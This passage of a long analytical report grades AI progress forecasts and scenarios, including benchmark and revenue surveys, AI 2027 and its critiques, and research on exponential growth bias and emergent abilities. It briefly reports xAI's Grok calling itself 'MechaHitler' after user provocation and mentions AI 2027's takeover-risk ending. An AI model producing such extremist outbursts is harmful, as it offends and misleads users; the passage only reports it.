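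The benchmark forecasts were good overall. The median forecast was almost exactly right twice, too high once and too low twice. On the logit scale, the errors on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld were about the same size in opposite directions, and the error on Cybench was nearly twice as large. Individual respondents' 80% intervals contained the five benchmark results 81% of the time on average. But fewer than half of the respondents gave valid intervals, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

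The median FrontierMath forecast was accurate because it combined two groups whose errors partly offset each other. Some people answered about a week before OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median of these earlier forecasts was around 30% below the final score, and the median of the later ones was around 10% above it.

Some respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts described the test as hard but did not extend its past scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. Respondents who overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified often expected them to follow an S-curve and, once in its steep part, to rise quickly towards 90%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores back, but OpenAI's audit the following month found faulty tests in about 16% of the benchmark, which makes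 it more plausible that such problems did lower scores.

The largest miss was on revenue, which was almost twice the median forecast. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, the three companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion, a third higher. It then grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, while the median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the outdated figure. On a logarithmic scale, the outdated starting figure and the underestimated growth each account for about half of the error.

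Many respondents had assumed that revenue would keep growing by a factor of two to three each year, but growth sped up. Even from the correct starting point, their assumed rate would have given at most $19 billion.

Respondents also expected public concern about technology to rise much more than it did. They gave a median chance of only 30% that OpenAI would raise its rating of its own models' biological, chemical and nuclear risks from medium to high, but OpenAI did raise it. Many had doubted that a model could invent a new kind of threat, but OpenAI's definition also covered giving people with basic training meaningful help to create a known one.

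Most respondents had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The respondents were about right on benchmarks, but those who expected such machines later did equally well, or very slightly better, so people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree completely about what those scores mean for the following decade. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* calls it naive to read the benchmark results as putting the world on track for such machines in 2030.

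Similarly, XPT participants' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with the probability they gave to a global catastrophe by 2100.

### Forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey, although she had overestimated nearly every benchmark and predicted only $17 billion of revenue. On 14 January 2026 she published forecasts in Planned Obsolescence for the end of 2026. Her median for METR's longest reported 50% time horizon was 24 hours, her 20th percentile was 15 hours, and her 80th percentile was about 40 hours.

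She had started from METR's estimate at the time for Claude Opus 4.5, which was 4 hours 49 minutes. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by December, and she added a few hours because progress might have sped up. Less than two months later, after METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she thought the actual December figure would be over 100 hours.

Most of the difference between her two forecasts comes from the choice of slope. From her starting point, the three doubling times that METR published at the end of January give time horizons of about 20, 41 and 112 hours. Her first forecast was close to the lowest figure, and her revised one was close to the highest. Even the middle figure was at the top of her original range. She had noticed that the recent pace might be faster but had allowed too little for it.

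The new evidence was also noisy, and Cotra didn't take the estimate for Opus 4.6 literally. In Planned Obsolescence, she pointed to agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months but were unusually well specified. METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours makes it hard to score either forecast, and its lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview excludes very little of the range above her original 20th percentile.

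Her other main capability forecast has done well so far. She expected the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise from 154 to 169 by December, which extended its recent growth of 15.5 points a year. GPT-6 Astra had reached 167 by September.

Cotra forecast $110 billion in revenue for the same three companies. She described this as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is only 3.6 times the 2025 figure of $30.5 billion. Repeating 2025's growth would have given about $146 billion, so her forecast implied slower growth, even though she had not anticipated the speedup the year before.

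Cotra also named five tasks that she thought AI systems had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of 2026, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. In August, she reviewed them in Planned Obsolescence (2026):

| Area | Easier task | Status | Harder task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon like a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
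| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film of festival quality | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a basic visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably done |

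Cotra's probabilities implied that AI systems would do four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of the year. By mid-August they had done two or three of the easier ones and perhaps one of the harder ones. She judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

Some of these grades are generous. Two AI models helped her score the list. She counted the mathematics paper because AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions, although several people told her the systems still couldn't explain such work well enough to write it up. She had also chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI, so the results may overstate progress on messier work, such as planning the wedding.

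A broader group of experts expected less progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. Respondents forecast what METR's longest 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

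If the horizon had followed the older, slower trend and doubled every seven months from the survey's opening date, it would have reached 3.4 hours by the end of December. That was exactly the experts' median forecast, though they may not have arrived at it by extending the trend. Doubling every four months would have given 6.4 hours.

The experts' longer-range forecasts were more cautious than any of METR's trends. The median expert gave an even chance that models would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Even from 1.5 hours, doubling every seven months would bring the horizon to eight hours by about September 2027. To go from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030, growth would have to slow to one doubling about every three years. Some experts may have had reasons to expect such a slowdown, or may have doubted that METR could keep measuring the horizon. The superforecasters'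 median was 2028, much closer to the old trend.

AI Digest's 2026 survey closed on 25 January and resolves at the end of the year. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. It also includes a question on the doubling time of METR's time horizon. In March, a Manifold prediction market on the same question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, put the chance of a doubling time under four and a half months at about 70%. The doubling time will be calculated from a line fitted to METR's results for leading models.

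### How much the record can show

The table compares some of these forecasts with what a plain extension of the trend would have given:

| Quantity | Forecasters' median | Trend extended | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, June 2023 (Hypermind) | 72.5% | 82% | 86.4% |
| MATH, June 2023 (Steinhardt) | 73% | 85% | 69.6% |
| AI revenue, December 2025 (AI Digest) | $16 billion | $13 to 19 billion | $30.4 billion |

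Relying more on past trends would have improved only some of these forecasts. Hypermind's contestants failed to extrapolate from past MMLU scores, and a rough line through those scores would have removed most of their error. Respondents who called Cybench hard without looking at its past scores seem to have made the same mistake. Revenue forecasters would still have been far too low if they had followed past growth more closely. On MATH, the trend line was too steep, and Steinhardt did well because he departed from it.

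The record contains fewer independent tests than questions. MATH and MMLU appear in the Hypermind contest, in Steinhardt's forecasts and in the XPT, so many of the results depended on two models, Minerva and GPT-4. The 421 people in the 2025 survey all forecast the same handful of outcomes, so the large number of forecasters makes the median steadier but doesn't add outcomes to test it against.

It is also hard to tell whether forecasters have improved. The XPT's participants in 2022 underestimated AI, while AI Digest's respondents were about right on benchmarks for 2025. But the later group consisted largely of people who already expected rapid progress. Similarly, Steinhardt noticed in 2023 that AI researchers who registered formal forecasts did better than he had expected from hallway conversations. He thought this was partly because the people willing to register were more likely to be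 right.

Most of these forecasts looked only one to three years ahead. The timing of a single release can matter more than the trend's slope over one year, as it did with Minerva, but the slope matters far more over ten. None of these contests has tested a ten-year forecast. The XPT's next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends holding frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away and recording how each type of forecaster performs. Such tournaments would be more informative if forecasters had to write down the trend they were using. In the 2025 survey, 33 people explained their revenue forecasts, but 22 of the explanations were too vague to show which revenue figure the forecaster had in mind. Some of these forecasters said only that they had extended previous trends.

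## Scenarios written from trend lines, and how they have been graded

A tournament question covers one number on one date, but a scenario is a connected story with dates, so its writer also has to work out how people and companies will respond to each new system and how their responses will shape the next one. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo worked on two of the best-known scenarios of AI progress. He wrote *What 2026 looks like* alone in August 2021, and published AI 2027 with colleagues at the AI Futures Project in April 2025.

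### Writing one year at a time

Kokotajlo explains his method in an interview with Collier, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He starts from the present and writes his best guess about the near future, inventing details where he has to. He then treats that guess as if it had happened and writes about the following year. A writer working from trends extends each one by a year, asks what people would do with the resulting systems, and repeats.

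AI 2027 describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose new model in late 2025 is good at programming and using the web. OpenBrain wants to stay ahead of its Chinese and American rivals, so it aims the model at AI research. The training that makes the model a good programmer also makes it a good hacker, so the company has to reassure the government. Trend lines give a rough idea of how capable the model would be, but the rest of the story comes from thinking about what a company in that position would do.

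### What 2026 looks like

Kokotajlo relied much less on trend lines in 2021. He says in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) that he based the earlier scenario almost entirely on intuition. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades its predictions for the first three years:

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
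| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of fully correct predictions fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. Some decline is natural, since each year of the scenario builds on guesses about the years before it.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI to beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025. Both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which did not happen. Some of the grades are a matter of opinion. He predicted that in 2024 the hype would fade and chatbots would gain users more slowly. One reader thought this was exactly right, although AI companies' revenues were growing very fast.

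This is an impressive record for a story written more than a year before ChatGPT. But people noticed the story because it turned out to be accurate, and worse scenarios from 2021 got much less attention.

### Where AI 2027 stops extending trends

Up to the end of 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends trends in computing power, revenue, benchmark scores and the length of tasks that AI can complete. Progress then speeds up. OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, fully automates programming in March 2027. By the end of the year it has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly everything. Whether AI then kills everyone depends on what governments do.

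The events of 2027 come from a model in which AI speeds up AI research. Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, takes apart one step of it, from a "superhuman coder" to an AI that can do all of AI research. The forecasters first estimated how long the step would take at human speed:

| Possibility | Chance | Years at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| The first superhuman coder can already do it, or nearly | 15% | 0 |
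| The missing skills need no more compute | 25% | 2 |
| The missing skills need more compute | 30% | 5 |
| The gap needs a scientific advance | 30% | 5 |

The average is 3.5 years, but in the model, AI makes research 5 times faster at the start of this step and 25 times faster by the end, which cuts the time to about 0.3 years. The next step would take people 19 years but takes the AI a few months.

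Lunt objects that all these numbers are guesses, which is true for this part of the scenario, because nobody has measured superhuman researchers over time and so there is no trend to extend. A reader can therefore accept every trend line in AI 2027 and still reject its ending. If AI made research only 2.5 times faster throughout, the step would take 1.4 years and superintelligence wouldn't arrive in 2027.

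### titotal's critique

The forecast date for the superhuman coder depends more on data, but it has problems too. A superhuman coder here is an AI that does a human researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. In 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, went through the code for the model that produces the date. One of the model's two methods starts from METR's 80% time horizon, then 15 minutes, and extends it until it reaches the length expected of such an AI. Eli Lifland, who had taken part in the 2021 forecasting contest, thought the horizon would have to reach ten years, while his colleague Nikola Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough.

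titotal pointed out that every simulation started from exactly 15 minutes, although METR's estimates have wide error bars. The forecasters had also used the recent doubling time, which might be a temporary burst. The most serious criticism was that they gave about 40% of the weight to a curve that rises faster than an exponential, with little justification for its particular shape. titotal drew two such curves, each with three adjustable constants, that both seemed to fit the past data closely. By 2030, one had become infinite and the other had reached only a few months.

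A simple calculation shows how much the shape matters. Suppose the first doubling takes five months:

| | Months to reach 6 weeks of work | Months to reach 10 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 5 months | 50 | 81 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 33 | 41 |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's. That difference delays the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder by more than two and a half years on the exponential curve, but by only eight months on the accelerating one. Assuming an accelerating curve therefore means that a large disagreement about what a superhuman coder requires has much less effect on the forecast date.

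Lifland checked the critique for errors before titotal published it. He accepted some of the criticisms and changed the model, but he disagreed about the method. Defenders of the forecast argued that it allowed for the difference between METR's tidy tasks and messy real work, though perhaps not enough. Others thought it unfair to hold forecasts to the standards of physics, because forecasting always involves some guesswork.

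titotal later said that METR's plain exponential had held up well for nearly a year, while AI 2027's accelerating curve had not. The AI Futures Project's own comparison is kinder to the accelerating curve, but the two shapes are so close over the first year that neither claim settles much.

### Grading AI 2027 by its pace

A scenario can be right about the order of events but wrong about their speed, so AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures the pace of each quantity relative to the scenario. If the scenario has a quantity doubling in six months and it actually takes twelve, the pace is 0.5.

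| Prediction | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 or earlier |
| Leading company's advantage over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. To get this figure, the project averaged the predictions within each category and then across categories, because 7 of the 15 concerned compute and would otherwise dominate. Depending on the type of average, this method gives 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

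The choice matters because the project uses the pace to move the scenario's dates. Stretching the time since April 2025 by each figure gives these dates for the events that AI 2027 places between January and December 2027:

| Pace | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| 65% | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the project's own adjusted estimate was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

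The result for METR's 80% time horizon depends on which forecast curve it is compared with. The horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that reached the superhuman coder in March 2027. But it was growing at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph published with AI 2027, which contained an error and had a steeper curve.

The other is uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research, which scored 17%. One of the scenario's authors said in a reply on the newsletter Second Thoughts that the score was low mainly because the team now thinks its estimate for early 2025 was too high. The low score is therefore little evidence of how fast uplift grew during 2025, but that estimate was the starting point for the part of the scenario that goes beyond trends. Measurements of uplift also conflict. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced developers worked more slowly when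 they could use early-2025 AI tools, while technical staff at Anthropic later gave a median estimate that AI doubled their coding output.

The project judged that most of the scenario's descriptive predictions for 2025 were on pace, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the project acknowledges that some were already true when it published the scenario. Agents struggled to find a wide audience, as predicted. The project also predicted that chatbots would no longer have unprompted outbursts as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. xAI's Grok then called itself "MechaHitler", though users had partly provoked it.

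Later grades are a little better. A preliminary analysis by the project in July 2026 put the pace nearer 75%. By then, revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent scorecard from April 2026, counts 27 of 53 predictions (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track, and four as behind. Excluding the 22 that are still emerging or not yet testable, the share is 87%. The tracker also finds that risks are arriving before the abilities that were supposed to cause them. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown security flaws on its own about a year before OpenBrain's model does so in the story.

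The time horizon is probably now well behind AI 2027's pace. In a typical model run at that pace, the 80% horizon reaches about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026. METR's longest 80% horizon in May was 3.1 hours, which would have to double every six weeks to reach 120 hours by December. METR can't measure the newest models well enough to check whether they are behind.

### The AI Futures Model and its moving median

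In December 2025 the project replaced its timelines model with the AI Futures Model. It still starts from METR's trend, but like Whitfill and colleagues it ties the time horizon to "effective compute" (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) instead of the date. The trend can then slow if compute or staff grow more slowly, and accelerate if AI speeds up research or longer tasks turn out to need few new skills.

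The model has three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, which can replace a company's entire programming staff. In the second, AI develops "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI does all the research. Progress accelerates by itself only if research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In some simulations superintelligence follows within months, and in others progress stalls until developers get more compute.

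With typical settings, the old model gave 2027 or 2028 for a superhuman coder, and the new one gave about 2032. The AI Futures Project says that changes to the model moved its median by 3 to 5 years, more than the new evidence did. The main change was a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old model's uncertainty interval couldn't have accounted for this error, because every simulation shared it.

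Lifland had allowed for such errors by setting his own median in April 2025 at 2030, later than the old model's December 2028. With his settings, the new model gave late 2030, which he adjusted to mid-2032, with an 80% interval from mid-2027 to 2085. When one user removed the new model's assumption that later doublings get easier, its forecast for the automated coder moved to 2042.

The AI Futures Project then shortened its timelines slightly in August 2026 and said it was more confident because it had better evidence. It now relied most on uplift in coding. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* argues that this was partly because uplift rises more regularly with effective compute than the time horizon does. On 10 November, the project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

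A METR report from inside Anthropic prompted this larger change. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%. He warns that some people are treating a possibility as the baseline. He also thinks forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal progress.

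The project's expected date went from 2027 or 2028 to the early 2030s and back to 2027 in nineteen months, although the milestones were not identical. Revising a forecast as evidence arrives is good practice, but anyone planning around one of these dates can expect the next update to move it by a year or more.

### Two slower scenarios

AI 2027's authors invited people to write alternatives. Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez (2025), in *A Medium Scenario*, describe a future in which AI does most office work but never becomes superintelligent, and young people drift into unemployment and AI companionship. Grading it against the evidence so far gives mixed results:

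| Prediction | Due | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 comes out just under a year after GPT-5 | Summer 2026 | Nearly right: it took 13 months |
| The step to GPT-6 is nowhere near as large as from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Summer 2026 | Too low |
| The speedup from reasoning models proves temporary | From late 2025 | Wrong so far |
| Agents become about as reliable as people | Summer 2026 | Too early |
| Hiring for office work falls by over two-thirds | Autumn 2026 | Unclear which statistic would settle it |
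| Unemployment reaches 6% | Winter 2026–27 | Not yet due |

On Epoch AI's capability scale, the step from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was 55% to 70% as large as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and took about half as long.

The scenario's central idea is that reliability is easy to improve and intelligence is hard. By winter 2026–27, its companies have nearly solved reliability but struggle to make models better at difficult, novel problems. Almost the opposite has happened. Agents still make too many mistakes to be left alone for days, but thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

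Lunt's predictions are for the end of 2027, so most are still open. Lunt expects language models to plateau because they are good only at "shallow" thinking, such as recall and step-by-step logic. Lunt argues that they can't do "deep" thinking, which makes new connections unconsciously, well because they lose most of their internal state each time they produce a word. Lunt therefore predicts that people will broadly agree that language models are plateauing, and that AI will produce important scientific breakthroughs only by accident.

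If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis holds up, the second prediction has already failed, unless most of the credit goes to Alpöge. The first also looks doubtful, since capability was still on trend in September 2026. But Lunt was right about some of AI's limits. In the same November post, thezvi describes AI as still "remarkably bad" at writing, as Lunt expected it to be through 2027.

Lunt also predicted that AI would stay on task for much longer and beat a wide variety of video games it hadn't played before. This prediction looks on track. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps over several months, and a month later Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play. The two games are very similar, and the models' training data probably included a lot about both.

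Both slower scenarios underestimated progress on hard problems, while AI 2027 overestimated the overall pace. Lunt got several details right despite a doubtful theory, so a scenario's score on individual predictions is limited evidence for the theory behind them.

### Why the whole story is unlikely

Even a very good scenario will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. Suppose a story contains ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is

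0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or 11%. There's still a 68% chance that at least eight are right, so the story can be mostly accurate even though the complete version is unlikely.

Setting every quantity in a scenario at its median doesn't make the whole scenario likely. If ten quantities are independent, each has a 50% chance of turning out at least as high as its median, but the chance that all ten do is about one in a thousand. The odds for a real scenario are somewhat better, because many of its details depend on how fast AI improves and so tend to be right or wrong together, like answers to the XPT's questions about language models.

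Writing a scenario one year at a time can also make its dates too early. Suppose a scenario has three stages that must happen in order, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking five. A writer who always picks the most likely next step will finish the story in three years, but the stages would take that little time only 22% of the time, and the median total is seven years. Similarly, AI 2027's authors have said that it was faster than their median forecasts but close to the single year that most of them thought most likely.

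Lifland acknowledges in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that vague statements are more likely to be true, but he says working through specific events is valuable even if any particular one is unlikely. The team tried to make AI 2027 as plausible as it could at that level of detail.

### What planners can use

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* compares AI scenarios to military planning. Governments prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and the consequences would be severe. The review recommends planning for AI scenarios in the same way, including some with very short timelines. Scenarios are useful for this because they make planners consider who would have to make which decisions, and in what order, while a median forecast date does not.

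The review also suggests deciding in advance which events should lead planners to abandon their assumptions. Its examples are AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI largely automating more than half of AI research. AI 2027 is useful for this because it makes many dated, checkable claims. Vaguer claims, like the fall in hiring in *A Medium Scenario*, are less useful because people can dispute whether they came true.

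The review also argues that forecasts are more useful when they are conditional. A minister who is given a 20% chance of some event still doesn't know whether a new policy would change that chance. A scenario writer can tell the same story twice with different decisions, as AI 2027 does with its two endings, but the comparison is only as good as the model behind both versions. The review therefore recommends that independent institutions routinely test influential models by challenging their main assumptions and checking them against results. titotal did much of that work for AI 2027 in his spare time.

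## Why forecasts that only extend trends surprise their readers

Trend forecasts surprise their readers partly because people are very bad at extending exponential growth in their heads, as psychologists have known since the 1970s.

### How people judge exponential growth

In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people five yearly values, 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what the value would be five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. Nine out of ten people guessed less than half of that.

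Two years later, Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summed up these guesses with a formula. If a quantity really grows by a factor of e^b each year, people answer as if it grew by

α · e^(βb)

Here β is the share of the growth rate that people take into account, and α is how willing they are in general to give large numbers. For most people, β was about 0.20 when they saw a table of numbers and only 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the example above, b is 1. If α is also 1, someone with a β of 0.20 would multiply by 1.22 a year and estimate about 400 after five years, which is 55 times too low. Someone reading a graph would estimate about 180.

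Economists call this exponential growth bias. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) defines it as the tendency to treat exponential growth as a straight line when judging it by intuition, and uses it to explain why people underestimate both loan interest rates and the future value of investments. For example, a person who repays a $1,000 loan in 12 monthly payments of $100 might think the interest rate is 20%, but it is about 35% because the debt shrinks with every payment. Households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar households.

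The Covid pandemic gave researchers a reason to look for better ways of explaining exponential growth. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, asked 459 students at Swiss universities about a country with 974 cases. They told some students that cases grew by 26% a day and others that cases doubled every three days, which is the same thing. Some had to say how many cases there would be after 30 days, and others how long it would take to reach a million:

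| | Told the growth rate | Told the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Median guess of cases after 30 days (correct: about 1 million) | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Share who guessed too few | 90% | 67% |
| Median guess of days to reach 1 million (correct: 30) | 30 | 30 |
| Share who guessed too many days | 42% | 21% |

Adding the first day's increase 30 times would give about 8,600 cases, so the median guess of 15,000 is much closer to this straight-line estimate than to the true figure. The students who knew the doubling time did far better, although their median guess was still two doublings short of the full ten. The question about time was the easiest, partly because errors look smaller when stated in days, but the share of people who erred in the biased direction also fell by about half or more.

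Knowing about the bias didn't protect these students from it. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, first found that Americans underestimated the growth of cases over the previous five days by 45.7%. They then gave some people a three-sentence warning about the bias, which partly corrected the error. But the warning also said that cases doubled every three days, which the comparison group wasn't told, so the doubling time may have helped more than the rest of the warning.

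In another of their studies, all participants knew the doubling time. Those who estimated the number of cases 15 days ahead in five three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than those who guessed the final number directly. Working year by year hadn't helped in Wagenaar's earlier experiments, probably because his participants had to estimate the growth factor themselves and so repeated the same mistake at every step.

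More data can make people's forecasts of exponential growth worse. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, showed 128 psychology students the same rise as three, five or seven numbers. Guesses from seven numbers were about a third as high as guesses from three. This is likely because people look at the differences between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when the same rise is divided into more steps. Someone who reads about every new AI model may similarly see many small improvements and miss how much they add up to.

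People extrapolate falling quantities much better than rising ones. When Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students decreasing series, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, about a quarter extrapolated correctly, and the typical student's answer implied more than half the true rate of decline. This suggests that readers might judge AI progress better from a falling error rate or the falling price of a fixed piece of work.

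### From epidemics to AI charts

Most charts of training compute and time horizons have a logarithmic axis, so readers only have to extend a straight line, which people are good at. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people and found that they extended straight-line trends precisely and with little bias. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people read graphs of an epidemic. Their predictions were far too low on ordinary axes but much closer on logarithmic ones.

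A logarithmic axis helps a reader find the right number, but the reader still has to work out what that number means in practice. On METR's chart, the distance from one hour to one day looks the same as the distance from one day to several weeks. A reader can correctly extend the line to tasks that take one month and still picture only a slightly better version of today's chatbot.

It's less clear how much of this applies to experts. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a research review, notes that even people with advanced training in mathematics show the bias. But Schonger and Sele asked participants not to use calculators, and Wagenaar and Timmers gave theirs 20 seconds for each problem. A forecaster who fits a line and does the arithmetic isn't relying on the intuition that these experiments tested.

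The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey on METR's 80% time horizon provides a rough check on whether forecasters think in straight lines. If the horizon kept rising by as many hours a month as the median expert expected for 2026, it would reach eight hours in 2028. The superforecasters gave that date, which fits straight-line thinking. But the median expert said 2030, which implies slower growth than a straight line would, so this bias alone can't explain that answer.

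Expecting a slowdown is often reasonable, because most exponential growth in ordinary life levels off. Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants may have applied that experience to a question that ruled out a slowdown.

### How steady progress produces sudden success

Even a reader who extends the line perfectly may be surprised by what it does to a particular task. Suppose that a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. If each step succeeds with probability p, and mistakes are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability p²⁰:

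| Success on each step | Success on a 20-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 12% | almost 0% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |

A seemingly small gain on each step, from 90% to 95%, triples the success rate on a 20-step task. Suppose the error rate on each step starts at 20% and halves every year. Over three years, success on each step rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and 97.5%, while success on the whole task rises from 1% to 12%, 36% and 60%. Someone who tracked only the success rate on each step would think progress was levelling off just as the system was becoming useful.

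The change is even more abrupt for a user who needs a certain level of reliability. An employer who will hand over the task only if the system completes it at least 80% of the time won't use the system when each step succeeds 95% of the time, but will start using it at 99%.

The formula assumes that the system never corrects its mistakes. If it corrects half of them, a 90% success rate on each step effectively becomes 95%. A model that learns to check its work can therefore get much better at long tasks while hardly improving at any single step.

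But even at AI's recent pace, an "abrupt" rise takes a year or two. To go from 10% to 90% success on the 20-step task, a system must cut its per-step error rate about 20-fold, or halve it 4.4 times. If errors halve every four months, that takes a year and a half. METR's curves are flatter because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. With the slope used earlier (β = 0.6), the same rise takes about seven doublings of the time horizon, or nearly two and a half years at four months per doubling.

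### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then their scores rose sharply. If many abilities behave like this, forecasts based on current scores will keep missing them.

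Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often come from how researchers score the answers. In arithmetic, a model usually gets credit only if every digit is right, so its score behaves like p²⁰ in the example above. When they instead counted the number of wrong digits, GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only for choosing the right option.

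Wei and colleagues had already mentioned that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual progress, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. They differ mostly on whether the jump comes from the model or from the scoring. A smooth measure is useful to forecasters because it shows progress before the all-or-nothing score moves. Users are often better served by the all-or-nothing score, since a nearly correct answer may be of little use to them, as when an accountant gets a total with one wrong digit.

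Later work supports parts of both positions. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's training loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. They saw this pattern even with smooth scoring, so the choice of score can't explain every jump. But the threshold was similar for models of different sizes, so forecasters can watch for it. Ruan and colleagues' results also suggest that forecasters can anticipate some jumps, since what looked like jumps turned out to be steep but smooth curves.

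In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) looked for earlier signs that models would gain an ability. They trained small models directly on a task, which made the ability appear at a lower level of general capability. They could sometimes use these results to predict when models without that extra training would gain the ability, up to about four times the training compute in advance. If training compute grows fourfold a year, that gives at most about a year's notice, and only if someone has chosen the right task to test.

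### Many copies of one worker

A developer can run many copies of the same model, but people usually imagine a more capable AI as a single, more capable person. This is the main reason Steinhardt's figure of 1.8 million years of work is startling, since GPT2030 would do that work with skills that some people already have.

Large numbers help most when one success is enough. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability

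1 − (1 − q)^k

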